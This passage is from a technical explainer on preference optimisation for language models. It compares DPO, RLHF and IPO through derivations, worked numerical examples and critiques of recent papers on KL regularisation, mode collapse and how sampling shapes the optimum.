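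Having a second network doesn't provide the protection either. A reward model trained on one label per pair minimises the same logistic loss as DPO, and under gradient flow its reward gap obeys the equation above with $\beta=1$, so with enough training it would produce enormous gaps too. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) proves that on a finite dataset, RLHF with a fully fitted reward model has the same set of optimal policies as DPO, provided that DPO searches the policies which those reward models induce. Any advantage RLHF has in protecting the policy must therefore come from how people fit reward models in practice. Azar and colleagues cite earlier work on the importance of regularising the reward, which makes their explanation credible but doesn't measure how much underfitting protects the policy.

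RLHF's second advantage is easier to defend. RLHF computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so moving probability to an unseen response like C increases the penalty. For a given reward function, the optimum is unique, so the absolute probabilities are determined. Whether they are good depends on the reward model's score for C, which has not been checked against any label.

### Early stopping and shared parameters

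DPO-trained models stay closer to the reference at larger $\beta$, although the optimum alone would not lead us to expect this. Hu and colleagues attribute it to the constraints of real training, such as early stopping, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and limited model capacity. The times in the table support the early-stopping explanation, at least for large $\beta$.

Early stopping keeps the policy from moving as far, but if each pair has its own margin and one label, it limits the margin equally for weak and strong preferences. All the margins follow the same curve during training, so whenever training stops, a pair on which raters split 51/49 has the same margin as one on which 99% of them agree.

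Parameter sharing makes the right stopping time differ between pairs. In the bag-of-words example, "the cat sat" starts to lose probability once the odds of "cat" over "dog" pass about 20 to 1. If it had instead been preferred to "a dog ran", which shares no words with it, training would have raised the probabilities of all three of its words equally, and the sentence's probability would have climbed towards 1/27, or 3.7%. Fisch and colleagues conclude that a single stopping time has to balance damage on similar pairs against underfitting on distinct ones.

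The same constraints also weaken the link between DPO and RLHF. Hu and colleagues prove that when both methods must choose from a restricted set of policies, their optima can differ, even if RLHF has the true reward. They tested this with three possible responses by adding the same weight-decay term to both objectives. The two solutions matched almost exactly without weight decay and moved further apart as it increased. This result is consistent with the theorem about fully fitted reward models, because that theorem restricts the reward model and then lets RLHF optimise the policy freely, while Hu and colleagues restrict the policy itself.

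In *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, an overlapping team (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) responds by rederiving DPO from a Gaussian estimation problem, without using RLHF. This seems sensible, because if early stopping is what keeps a DPO model usable, a proof about DPO's unconstrained optimum can't explain why the model is good.

Shared parameters also offer the best defence of DPO against the one-label problem. Suppose a dataset contains a hundred pairs that the model cannot tell apart, each with one label, and 80 of the labels favour the same kind of response. The model has to use one margin for all of them, so the loss has a finite minimum at $\beta h = \log\frac{80}{20} \approx 1.39$, just as it would if a hundred raters had judged a single pair and split 80 to 20.

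If the model can fit every label at once, larger margins lower the loss on all pairs together, and the loss again has no finite minimum. Fisch and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because policies have billions of parameters and datasets have far fewer pairs. But a model that sees each pair only once or twice may never memorise the individual labels, even if it has the capacity to.

### When DPO and RLHF are equivalent

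Yang and colleagues state their extra condition as a theorem: DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if, on every pair,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} > -\frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta},$$

which is the condition that the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response more probability than the rejected one. Their appendix concedes that the algebra behind DPO works without it. They defend the condition as a requirement for the two objectives to have the same optimum.

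The two halves of their proof rely on different kinds of data. The "if" half shows that the RLHF optimum reproduces the Bradley–Terry choice probabilities, which makes it optimal for DPO when labels occur in those proportions. This step doesn't need the condition. The "only if" half shows that raising the margin of a pair that violates the condition slightly above the RLHF optimum lowers the DPO loss. With one label, raising the margin always lowers the loss, so the same step works on a pair that satisfies the condition. The proof therefore supports a distinction based on how pairs are labelled. Whether or not the condition holds, DPO and RLHF agree when labels occur in the population's proportions, but DPO's optimum differs from the RLHF optimum for the true, finite reward when each pair has one label and its own margin.

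Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. The average of $(r(y_w)-r(y_l))/\beta$ in their data is 0.20, so the average reward gap is 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of that size means that 50.5% of raters would choose the preferred response, so the reward scores are probably not on the scale that the theorem assumes. Larger gaps would lower the share of violating pairs. The result still shows that the reference model often gives the rejected response more probability than the preferred one, and by a wide margin, since the log odds have a standard deviation of about 47.

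They also argue that DPO can get stuck on such pairs, because its gradient weakens before the policy favours the preferred response. If the preferred response starts 47 nats behind the rejected one, the weight on the gradient falls from 0.5 to about 0.009 by the time the two are equally likely. Under the gradient-flow equation, the policy reaches this point at $t\approx 11{,}000$, roughly a hundred times as long as the 50/50 policy needed to reach 99%. A real run may well stop before then, with the rejected response still more likely.

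## What the penalty does when the model's own outputs are near-deterministic

Argilla's version of the claim is that the penalty weakens as the model's own outputs become nearly deterministic. We can test this with a model that has only two possible responses.

Let $q$ be the policy's probability of the first response, and let $\theta=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ be its log odds, which training adjusts directly. Write $q_{\text{ref}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the same quantities in the reference, and $\Delta r$ for the first response's reward minus the second's. Up to a constant, the RLHF objective is

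$$J = q\,\Delta r - \beta\Big[q\log\frac{q}{q_{\text{ref}}} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-q_{\text{ref}}}\Big].$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $\Delta r-\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. Since $q$ changes with $\theta$ at the rate $q(1-q)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = q(1-q)\big[\Delta r - \beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

The penalty's share of this is a pull of $\beta\,q(1-q)(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ back towards the reference. With an even reference and $\beta=1$, it takes these values:

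| $\theta$ | Probability of the first response | Penalty's pull |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.033 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0005 |

The pull peaks at about 0.22, when $q$ is near 82%, and then fades even though the policy is still moving away. To that extent the popular claim is right. But the reward's pull, $q(1-q)\Delta r$, fades by the same factor, so the penalty loses no ground to the reward. The two still balance at $\theta=\theta_{\text{ref}}+\Delta r/\beta$, which is the closed-form optimum. (The previous sections' trouble was an infinite $\Delta r$, which leaves no balance point.)

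The table gives the penalty's rate of growth per unit of log odds. An earlier section gave the rate per unit of probability, which goes to infinity near certainty. The two results are consistent because, near certainty, a whole unit of log odds barely changes the probability.

The fading makes recovery slow. Suppose a faulty reward has driven the policy to $\theta=10$, and the trainer then removes the reward so that only the penalty acts. In the same units of learning rate times steps, going from 10 to 5 takes about 2,450, and going from 5 to 1 takes only about 42. Adam would reduce the difference.

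Unlike RLHF's gradient, the DPO gradient derived earlier lacks the factor $q(1-q)$. On a recorded pair, it depends only on $\beta$ and the margin $h=\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}$, and it shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference, whether or not the policy is confident. Suppose the policy and the reference both put 99.995% on the response that raters reject. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reward gap of 1, DPO's initial gradient on $\theta$ is about 1,100 times as large as RLHF's, because DPO trains on both recorded responses however rarely the policy would produce them.

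### Responses the model has stopped producing

RLHF estimates the penalty by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own samples. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and the policy now gives B a probability of one in a million. Almost every batch contains only A, and each sample of A contributes $\log(0.999999/0.5)\approx0.69$. The true divergence is also about 0.69, so the estimate of its size is accurate.

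The gradient estimate is much worse. About 95% of the expected gradient comes from samples of B, which are rare but each contribute a very large push. B has a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 samples, in which case the penalty does almost nothing to restore its probability.

*TMPO* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, notes that, by definition, an outcome to which the policy gives zero probability adds zero to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, however likely it is under the reference. Collapse is still penalised, because B's lost probability has to go to A, which makes the divergence $\log 2$ here. *TMPO* therefore goes too far in inferring that a policy can collapse "without penalty".

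Most of this literature calls $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the reverse KL and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ the forward KL. The forward KL goes to infinity as the probability of B approaches zero. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $q-q_{\text{ref}}$, which approaches one half in this example instead of zero. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) objects that forward KL needs samples from the target distribution, which are intractable to obtain. That is a serious difficulty when the target is the optimal policy $\pi^*$, but when the target is the reference, the trainer can sample from the reference model, and half of those samples will be B.

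### A near-deterministic reference

The penalty becomes very strong when the reference model is near-deterministic. If the wrong response has log odds of 10 over the right one under the reference, the right one needs a reward advantage of $10\beta$ to become equally likely.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization*, work through a choice between two actions where the reference policy picks the first 98% of the time and the second earns 0.6 more reward. At a penalty strength equivalent to $\beta=0.5$, the KL-penalised optimum picks the better action only 6.3% of the time. (They call this direction of the divergence "forward", the reverse of the usage above.) Moving entirely to the better action would incur a penalty of $0.5\times\log 50\approx1.96$, far more than the 0.6 gain in reward. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each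 distribution with their average and never exceeds $\log 2$, the penalty would be at most 0.35, and the optimum picks the better action 90.5% of the time. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the reward for the rare action is accurate.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found a more extreme version of this problem in simulated robot control. Their reference policies were Gaussian distributions over movements, which a neural network had learned from expert demonstrations. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the network's variance shrank almost to zero, where it should have been largest. The KL between two Gaussians includes the squared difference of their means divided by twice the reference's variance, so a difference of 1 adds 50 nats when the reference's standard deviation is 0.1 and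 5,000 when it is 0.01. The gradient also grows without limit as the variance shrinks, and training became slow and unstable. A minimum variance would limit both, but the penalty would still pull the policy towards bad actions. Rudner and colleagues got better results from a reference whose variance rises away from the demonstrations.

Language models choose among discrete tokens, so their KL penalty grows much more slowly than a Gaussian policy's. Making a response a hundred times rarer under the reference adds only $\log 100\approx4.6$ nats to the penalty for always giving it. An overconfident reference could still keep a language model giving a bad answer, but the exploding-gradient result applies to Gaussian policies.

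### Collapse with checkable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for example by running unit tests on code, and typically gives a reward of 1 or 0. These rewards are finite, so the argument from infinite reward gaps does not apply. Trained models still often produce less varied outputs than the original model. They succeed more often on a single attempt, but their chance of at least one success in many attempts can fall below the original model's.

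*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) defines this collapse as a large fall in the effective number of distinct kinds of correct solution, computed as the exponential of their entropy. Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones doesn't count as collapse, because it is just successful learning.

By this definition, the penalised optimum need not collapse, because it multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}/Z$, which preserves their ratios. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) proves that as $\beta$ goes to zero, the optimum approaches his "filtered model", the reference restricted to its correct answers. The proof assumes that the reference gives every response some probability and that the policy can represent any distribution. The forward KL from the filtered model to the optimum goes to zero, but the reverse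 KL is infinite at every positive $\beta$, because any chance of a wrong answer, however small, makes it infinite. Trainers therefore cannot use reverse KL to the filtered model as a loss.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, make the same observation about ratios. Their toy problem had 100 actions and two separate rewarded regions. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR method that scores each sampled answer against others for the same prompt, covered both regions at every positive $\beta$. Among equally correct answers, the optimum preserves the reference's imbalance in probability without increasing it, whereas *SAGE* (2026) claims that reverse-KL training increasingly concentrates probability where the reference already has most of it.

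On the way to the optimum, however, plain gradient ascent on the reward pushes each response's logit by the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, and two correct answers have probabilities of 60% and 20%, with wrong answers making up the rest. The average reward is 0.8, so the pushes on the correct answers are 0.12 and 0.04. The likelier answer's lead grows because it gets three times the push for the same reward.

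Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where this process ends for GRPO without a penalty, treating each kind of solution as one option with its own logit. If the checker is better than chance, whichever correct option starts out most probable ends up with all the probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to maximising expected reward, and treats the KL penalty as only opposing that collapse. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, which removes the more likely answer's advantage.

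Rad and colleagues add a KL penalty and prove that, for any positive $\beta$, the probability of a wrong answer settles strictly between 0 and 1. Their equation overstates how far from 0 or 1 it settles, because it applies the fading factor to the reward's effect but not to the penalty's. They derive the penalty's effect from a natural gradient, which rescales steps to keep the log odds moving near certainty. With an even reference, a perfect checker, one right and one wrong option, $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of 1, the equation gives the wrong answer a probability of about 3%. If the factor applies to both effects, it cancels where they balance. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group, which for groups of eight widens the reward gap to at most about 2.6. The wrong answer's probability then settles at less than one in a hundred billion. Their experiments used $\beta=0$,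 so they test neither figure.

Dymetman argues that collapse occurs because real models cannot represent the filtered model. A network can easily memorise one correct answer but may be unable to spread its probability over all the correct answers in the right proportions. As $\beta$ shrinks, any gain in correctness outweighs the distance from the reference, so training favours narrow policies. He describes this as a qualitative prediction and "not a formal guarantee".

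His example has 27 sequences of three symbols. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, which is true of nine of them. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one. At $\beta=0.2$ it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at $\beta=0.01$ it puts 99.6% on 000 alone.

The restriction explains the fall from nine sequences to three, because a policy that obeys it can't use more than three and always be correct, but it doesn't explain the fall from three to one. A policy that varies the first symbol and copies it twice is also always correct, and with suitable probabilities for that symbol it is closer to the reference than one that always gives 000. It therefore scores higher on the penalised objective, but gradient ascent failed to find it. A likely reason is that the penalty's pull towards the reference fades. Dymetman also reports collapse at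 small $\beta$ in a model without the restriction, and found that starting from a solution for a moderate $\beta$ substantially reduced it.

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) attributes collapse to the optimum itself. It defines a strategy as a group of responses that training updates reinforce or suppress together. It proves that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by enough relative to $\beta$, the optimum under a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty puts almost all its probability on the best strategy. This is compatible with the proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that every response keeps some probability, however small.

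This result assumes that each strategy is a single option with a fixed reward. Suppose two methods for solving a problem are equally likely under the reference, and one is correct 90% of the time and the other 70%. If each method's reward is its success rate, then at $\beta=0.05$ the optimal policy over methods favours the better one by $e^{0.2/0.05}$, or about 55 to 1. If the policy can instead reweight individual responses, it keeps the correct solutions from both methods, and the odds are only about 9 to 7. Which case applies depends on how well training can separate good and bad attempts at the same method.

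Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen and Phi language models. Runs with either penalty lost accuracy abruptly late in training, just as runs without one did. This is good evidence that a fixed penalty can fail in practice, but it doesn't establish that a reward gap between strategies caused the failure, since the slow recovery of lost responses could produce a similar result.

### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

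Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, distinguish two ways fine-tuning can fail. The trainer can define the wrong target distribution, or training can fail to reach the right one. Near-certain preferences cause the first failure, and the shrinking gradient of a near-deterministic policy contributes to the second.

Their target is the optimum $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. In Bayesian terms, the reference is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for each response, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. The first section rewrote the RLHF objective as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is a standard way to approximate a posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole sequences of an agent's actions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the same Bayesian reading to explain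 why a large $\beta$ gives a modest update, while a very small one treats the evidence as certain. A preference probability of 1 has that effect at every $\beta$, so training on a single label treats one rater's choice as if it could not be wrong.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty belongs in the objective, and is more than a way to compensate for bad rewards, because without it the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses. They consider this a flaw even if the reward is perfect, since a language model should produce a range of text. They acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

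A low-entropy policy is sometimes what the user wants. A model that always gives the correct answer to a sum loses nothing by being deterministic, and an agent should usually take the action it expects to work best. If a user wants ten different story ideas, the trainer can reward variety directly, and there is no particular reason to think the reference model has the right amount of it. Korbak and colleagues partly concede this for translation and summarisation, where a user may need only one good output. But they argue that a full distribution still lets the developer measure the model's uncertainty, and that methods which draw many samples often beat the single most likely output.

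The objection also assumes that the reward can identify the best response, which the over-optimisation experiments described earlier give reason to doubt.

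## IPO: limiting what a certain preference can earn

Azar and colleagues attributed the weakening of KL regularisation under near-certain preferences to the logit of the preference probability, which has no upper limit. They proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the probability itself as the reward. A response's reward is therefore at most 1, however strongly raters prefer it.

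### From a bounded reward to a squared loss

With $\Psi(p)=p$ in the ΨPO objective, a response's score is its win rate against the distribution $\mu$ that produced the compared responses:

$$w(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y')\big].$$

The closed form from the first section then gives $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}$. Two win rates differ by at most 1, so the optimum can multiply the reference's odds between two responses by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and 1.2 at $\beta=5$. The optimum must also score at least as well as the reference, which has no KL penalty. Its penalty therefore cannot exceed its gain in expected win rate, which is at most 1, so its KL divergence is at most $1/\beta$.

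A trainer could run RLHF with the win rate as the reward, but that means estimating win rates and doing reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues wanted a loss that works directly on recorded pairs, as DPO's does. They get there in four steps:

1. As in the derivation of DPO, take logs of the closed form for two responses and subtract, which leaves $h_{\pi^*}(y,y') = \big(w(y)-w(y')\big)/\beta$.
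2. The optimal policy satisfies this equation for every pair, so square the error and average over pairs drawn from $\mu$. The resulting loss, $\mathbb{E}\big[\big(h_\pi - (w(y)-w(y'))/\beta\big)^2\big]$, is never negative and is zero at $\pi^*$.
3. Nobody knows the win rates, so replace their difference with the recorded label $I$, which is 1 if the rater picked $y$ and 0 if the rater picked $y'$. The loss becomes $\mathbb{E}\big[(h_\pi - I/\beta)^2\big]$.
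4. Use each recorded pair in both orders, once with label 1 and once with label 0. The average of the two terms is
$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2 + h^2\Big] = \Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, so the IPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h_\pi(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

Step 3 looks wrong at first. For two equally good responses the label averages one half, while the difference in win rates is zero. The replacement fails for individual pairs and works only on average over all of them. To see why, expand both squares. The $h^2$ terms match, and terms without $\pi$ don't matter, so only the product of $h$ with the label or with the win-rate difference needs checking. Let $u(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, so that $h=u(y)-u(y')$. With labels, the product averages

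$$\mathbb{E}[u\,w] - \mathbb{E}[u\,(1-w)] = \mathbb{E}[u\,(2w-1)].$$

With win rates, it averages $2\,\mathbb{E}[u\,w]-2\,\mathbb{E}[u]\,\mathbb{E}[w]$, which is the same number because the average win rate of $\mu$ against itself is one half. The two losses therefore differ by a constant and have the same minimiser.

The argument holds only if the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. Many real datasets don't meet this condition, including UltraFeedback, which is usually used by pairing the best response with a random one.

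Multiplying the loss by $\beta$ and expanding it gives $\beta h^2 - h$ plus a constant. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a form close to this in their code for *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. As the margin $h$ grows, the reward $h$ grows at a constant rate of 1 and the penalty $\beta h^2$ grows at a rate of $2\beta h$, so the two rates are equal at $h=1/(2\beta)$. In DPO with one label, by contrast, the penalty always grows more slowly than the reward.

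Azar and colleagues also prove that $\pi^*$ is the only minimum of the population loss, local or global. The theorem assumes that $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ have the same support, meaning they give nonzero probability to the same responses, and it covers only policies with that support. The proof gives each response its own logit, which makes the loss a convex quadratic in the logits. The loss is flat only in the direction that adds the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the policy. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* proves a similar match between the loss and the objective for estimated preferences, again under a support condition. A neural network doesn't have a separate logit for each response, so its loss need not be convex.

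### Two responses

Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy and $\mu$ each give them equal probability, and the first is always preferred to the second. Half the time the first response is compared with itself, which counts as a win probability of 1/2, and half the time it is compared with the second and wins. Its win rate is therefore 3/4, and the second's is 1/4. The optimal policy gives the first response probability $\sigma\big(\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)$. If the first response is instead preferred with probability $p$, the gap in win rates is $p-\frac12$, and the optimal policy gives it probability $\sigma\big((p-\frac12)/\beta\big)$.

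| Preference probability $p$ | IPO, $\beta=0.1$ | IPO, $\beta=1$ | IPO, $\beta=5$ | DPO, $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.525 | 0.505 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.515 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.62 | 0.524 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.62 | 0.525 | 1 (limit) |

In the bottom row, $\beta$ controls the outcome under IPO but has no effect under DPO. Raising the preference probability from 0.99 to 1 makes DPO's margin infinite but hardly changes IPO's policy.

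However, the same value of $\beta$ has different effects in IPO and DPO. When preferences are nearly evenly split, the logit rises four times as fast as the probability, so IPO at $\beta=1$ moves the policy about as far as DPO at $\beta=4$. Comparing the two at equal $\beta$ will therefore make IPO look more strongly regularised, even on pairs where the preference is not close to certain.

A bounded reward also does not guarantee a cautious policy. At $\beta=0.01$, even a 60/40 preference gives the preferred response more than 99.99% of the probability. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* credits IPO's bounded preferences with resolving DPO's over-optimisation. They do resolve the over-optimisation that comes from infinite rewards, but a trainer who sets $\beta$ too low can still over-optimise a preference that raters hold only weakly or that the data misrepresent.

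The bound is very restrictive for long responses. At $\beta=0.1$, RLHF's optimum gives the earlier 200-token response half of the total probability once the preference for it passes 0.999999. Under IPO, the response's advantage in win rate is at most one half, so no preference can raise its probability that far unless $\beta$ is below about 0.0036.

The identity mapping also corrects the ranking in the earlier example, where the logit made A 16 times as likely as B even though 60% of raters preferred B. With win rates, B scores 0.70 and A scores 0.63, which makes B only about 7% more likely than A at $\beta=1$.

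### Sensitivity to the strength of a preference

IPO's population objective weights all changes in $p$ equally. In the two-response case, raising $p$ from 0.50 to 0.60 adds $0.1/\beta$ to IPO's margin, while raising it from 0.9900 to 0.9933 adds only $0.0033/\beta$. DPO's margin grows by the same amount in both cases, so IPO is more sensitive to preference strength in the sense that its margin reflects the difference between these two changes. At the same $\beta$, however, DPO's margin responds more to any given change in $p$, because the slope of the logit is never below 4, compared with a slope of 1 for IPO before dividing by $\beta$.

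With one label per pair, the loss no longer contains $p$, so every pair has the target $1/(2\beta)$, whether raters split 51/49 or 99/1. This target is equivalent to $\beta h=\frac12$, which under Bradley–Terry is the right margin for a pair on which 62% of raters agree. IPO therefore moves the policy too far on more closely contested pairs and not far enough on clearer ones. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, criticises IPO for this uniform target and considers its effect on the clearer pairs overly conservative.

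The criticism of the target is correct, but the accompanying comparison with DPO is uneven. Rho writes that DPO, unlike IPO, targets the true reward margin. This is true when the labels on a pair reflect the population's split. With one label and a free margin for each pair, DPO also has the same target for every pair, an infinite margin. IPO also adjusts to the population's split when it has enough labels. If 80 out of 100 labels on a pair favour one response, the average IPO loss is smallest at $h=0.3/\beta$, compared with $0.5/\beta$ when the labels are unanimous. The same holds if the 100 labels come from 100 pairs that the model cannot tell apart.

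IPO's target is finite and the same for every pair, which also limits the damage from a misleading label. If a pair's only label favours the worse response and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, IPO at $\beta=1$ still leaves the better response with 38% of the probability, while DPO's optimum leaves it with none.

Trainers who have a better estimate of $p$ can use it in the loss. Calandriello and colleagues estimate $p$ with a trained preference model, then average the loss over both possible outcomes, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$. This moves the target to $(p-\frac12)/\beta$. Rho's own loss uses a reward model to estimate how strong the preference is in each pair.

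### Responses outside the data

Like DPO's loss, the IPO loss depends only on ratios, so multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, conclude from this that KL regularisation fails in IPO as it does in DPO.

This example has three responses (A, B and C), a uniform reference and $\beta=1$. Raters have compared only A and B, and A won. The first row shows the optimum of the KL-penalised objective if raters would split evenly between C and A and between C and B, and $\mu$ is uniform over A and B.

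| Policy | A | B | C | IPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended optimum | 42% | 25% | 33% | 0 | 0.02 |
| C excluded | 62% | 38% | 0% | 0 | 0.44 |
| Almost always C | 0.062% | 0.038% | 99.9% | 0 | 1.09 |

All three policies are optimal for the recorded pair. The uniqueness theorem excludes such cases through its support condition.

In this respect, controlling only probability ratios is the same problem as having no unique optimum. If the recorded pairs link every possible response, directly or through others, their probability ratios and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 determine the whole policy, so the common factor has to be 1. Jiang and colleagues accept that their objection applies only when the data impose too few constraints, but they think this is almost always the case. That seems undeniable for language models, because the number of possible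 responses is vastly larger than any dataset.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) make the objection precise in *The Importance of Online Data* by proving that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage, which requires a bound on how much likelier any policy can make any response than the reference does. Online RLHF needs such a bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. Without global coverage, a policy trained offline can end up at an infinite KL divergence from the reference. A language model gives every response some probability, so its divergence would be finite, but it could still be hundreds of nats for long responses. Their analysis assumes bounded true rewards, so this failure can occur even when no preference is certain, and IPO's bounded reward does not prevent it. They propose adding a KL penalty, computed on the policy's own samples,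 to the offline loss, and they do this for DPO.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes an experiment which suggests that missing coverage affects training in practice. The researchers trained a strong policy with 4,000 steps of online IPO, used it to generate a dataset, and then ran offline IPO on that dataset. In theory, the resulting policy should have a higher win rate against the one that generated the data, but performance barely improved as the KL divergence grew. The paper attributes this to a failure of the support condition, because a strong policy samples from only a small part of the response space. That explanation is plausible, although the result alone doesn't rule out others.

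IPO can be partly defended because its gradient is zero once a pair reaches its target, so the loss allows drift but does not keep pushing the policy. In the earlier bag-of-words example, DPO keeps raising the odds of "cat" over "dog" until "cat cat cat" has most of the probability. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO stops at odds of $e^5$, or about 148 to 1. The preferred sentence, "the cat sat", then has a probability of 0.15%, up slightly from 0.10%. But "cat cat cat", which was not in any comparison, has risen from 0.10% to 22% without adding to the loss.

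### Adding an implied comparison

Fisch and colleagues raise a different objection. Suppose raters preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$ and $y_2$ to $y_3$. IPO can meet both targets exactly, which puts $y_1$ ahead of $y_3$ by two targets, a margin of $1/\beta$. Now add the comparison that these two imply, in which $y_1$ beats $y_3$. Its target is also $1/(2\beta)$, so the loss now penalises the existing margin for being too large. If $T$ is the target and $\gamma$ the margin between neighbours, the total loss is

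$$2(\gamma-T)^2+(2\gamma-T)^2,$$

which is smallest at $\gamma=\frac23T$. The margin between $y_1$ and $y_3$ falls from $2T$ to $\frac43T$. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the best response over the worst drop from about 22,000 to about 790. Fisch and colleagues prove the general version, in which adding all implied comparisons to a chain of $n$ responses reduces the margin between its ends from $(n-1)T$ to $\frac{2(n-1)}{n}T$. They argue that a direct win for $y_1$ should increase confidence that it is better than $y_3$, yet IPO draws the two closer together.

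The smaller margin is the correct one under IPO's objective. If the preferences are certain and $\mu$ is uniform over the three responses, the win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The highest and lowest differ by 2/3, which gives a margin of $\frac{2}{3\beta} = \frac43T$. IPO assumes that responses are drawn independently from $\mu$, in which case the pair $y_1$ and $y_3$ would appear as often as each of the other two pairs. The dataset with only two comparisons broke this assumption, so it gave the wrong margin. Since $h$ is a difference in win rates divided by $\beta$, it does not measure confidence.

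This reply is a stronger defence of IPO's objective than of its loss. Preference datasets rarely contain every pair, and when the compared pairs form a long chain, minimising the loss can push the margin between the ends past the limit that motivated IPO. If ten responses are compared only with their neighbours, that margin is $4.5/\beta$, whereas the objective limits it to $1/\beta$ because no two win rates can differ by more than 1.

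### How the sampling of pairs changes the optimum

Even with unlimited data, IPO's optimum depends on $\mu$, because each response's win rate is an average over opponents drawn from $\mu$. The two-response example doesn't show this dependence, since the gap in win rates there is $p-\frac12$ for any $\mu$. The dependence appears once there is a third response.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a good response to a decent one, and everyone prefers either of them to nonsense. If 80% of the sampled responses are nonsense, the good and decent responses are mostly compared with nonsense, which both always beat, so their win rates differ by only 0.04. If 10% are nonsense, the difference is 0.18. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO's optimum multiplies the odds of good over decent by 1.5 in the first case and by 6 in the second. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences in the limit where the wins over nonsense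 are certain, and DPO's population optimum then has the same margin between good and decent in both cases.

How often each response is sampled can also change which one ranks first. Suppose 60% of raters prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 95% prefer Y to Z. X beats each of the others in a direct comparison, so it is the Condorcet winner. But if all three are sampled equally often, Y has a higher win rate than X, 0.62 to 0.57, because Y beats Z so reliably. If X, Y and Z make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the samples, X leads by 0.54 to 0.49.

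Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences that has one. For each such set, some distribution does, and the one they construct gives more weight to the better responses. This is of limited help to a trainer, who would need to know the preferences before choosing the distribution.

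They also prove that IPO always ranks responses correctly when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$, raters prefer $i$ to $k$ at least as strongly as they prefer either $i$ to $j$ or $j$ to $k$. X, Y and Z violate this, because raters prefer X to Z less strongly than they prefer Y to Z. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy it, so for them sampling affects only the size of the margins. Under a further condition, sampling more from the top of the ranking widens those margins.

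### Online IPO

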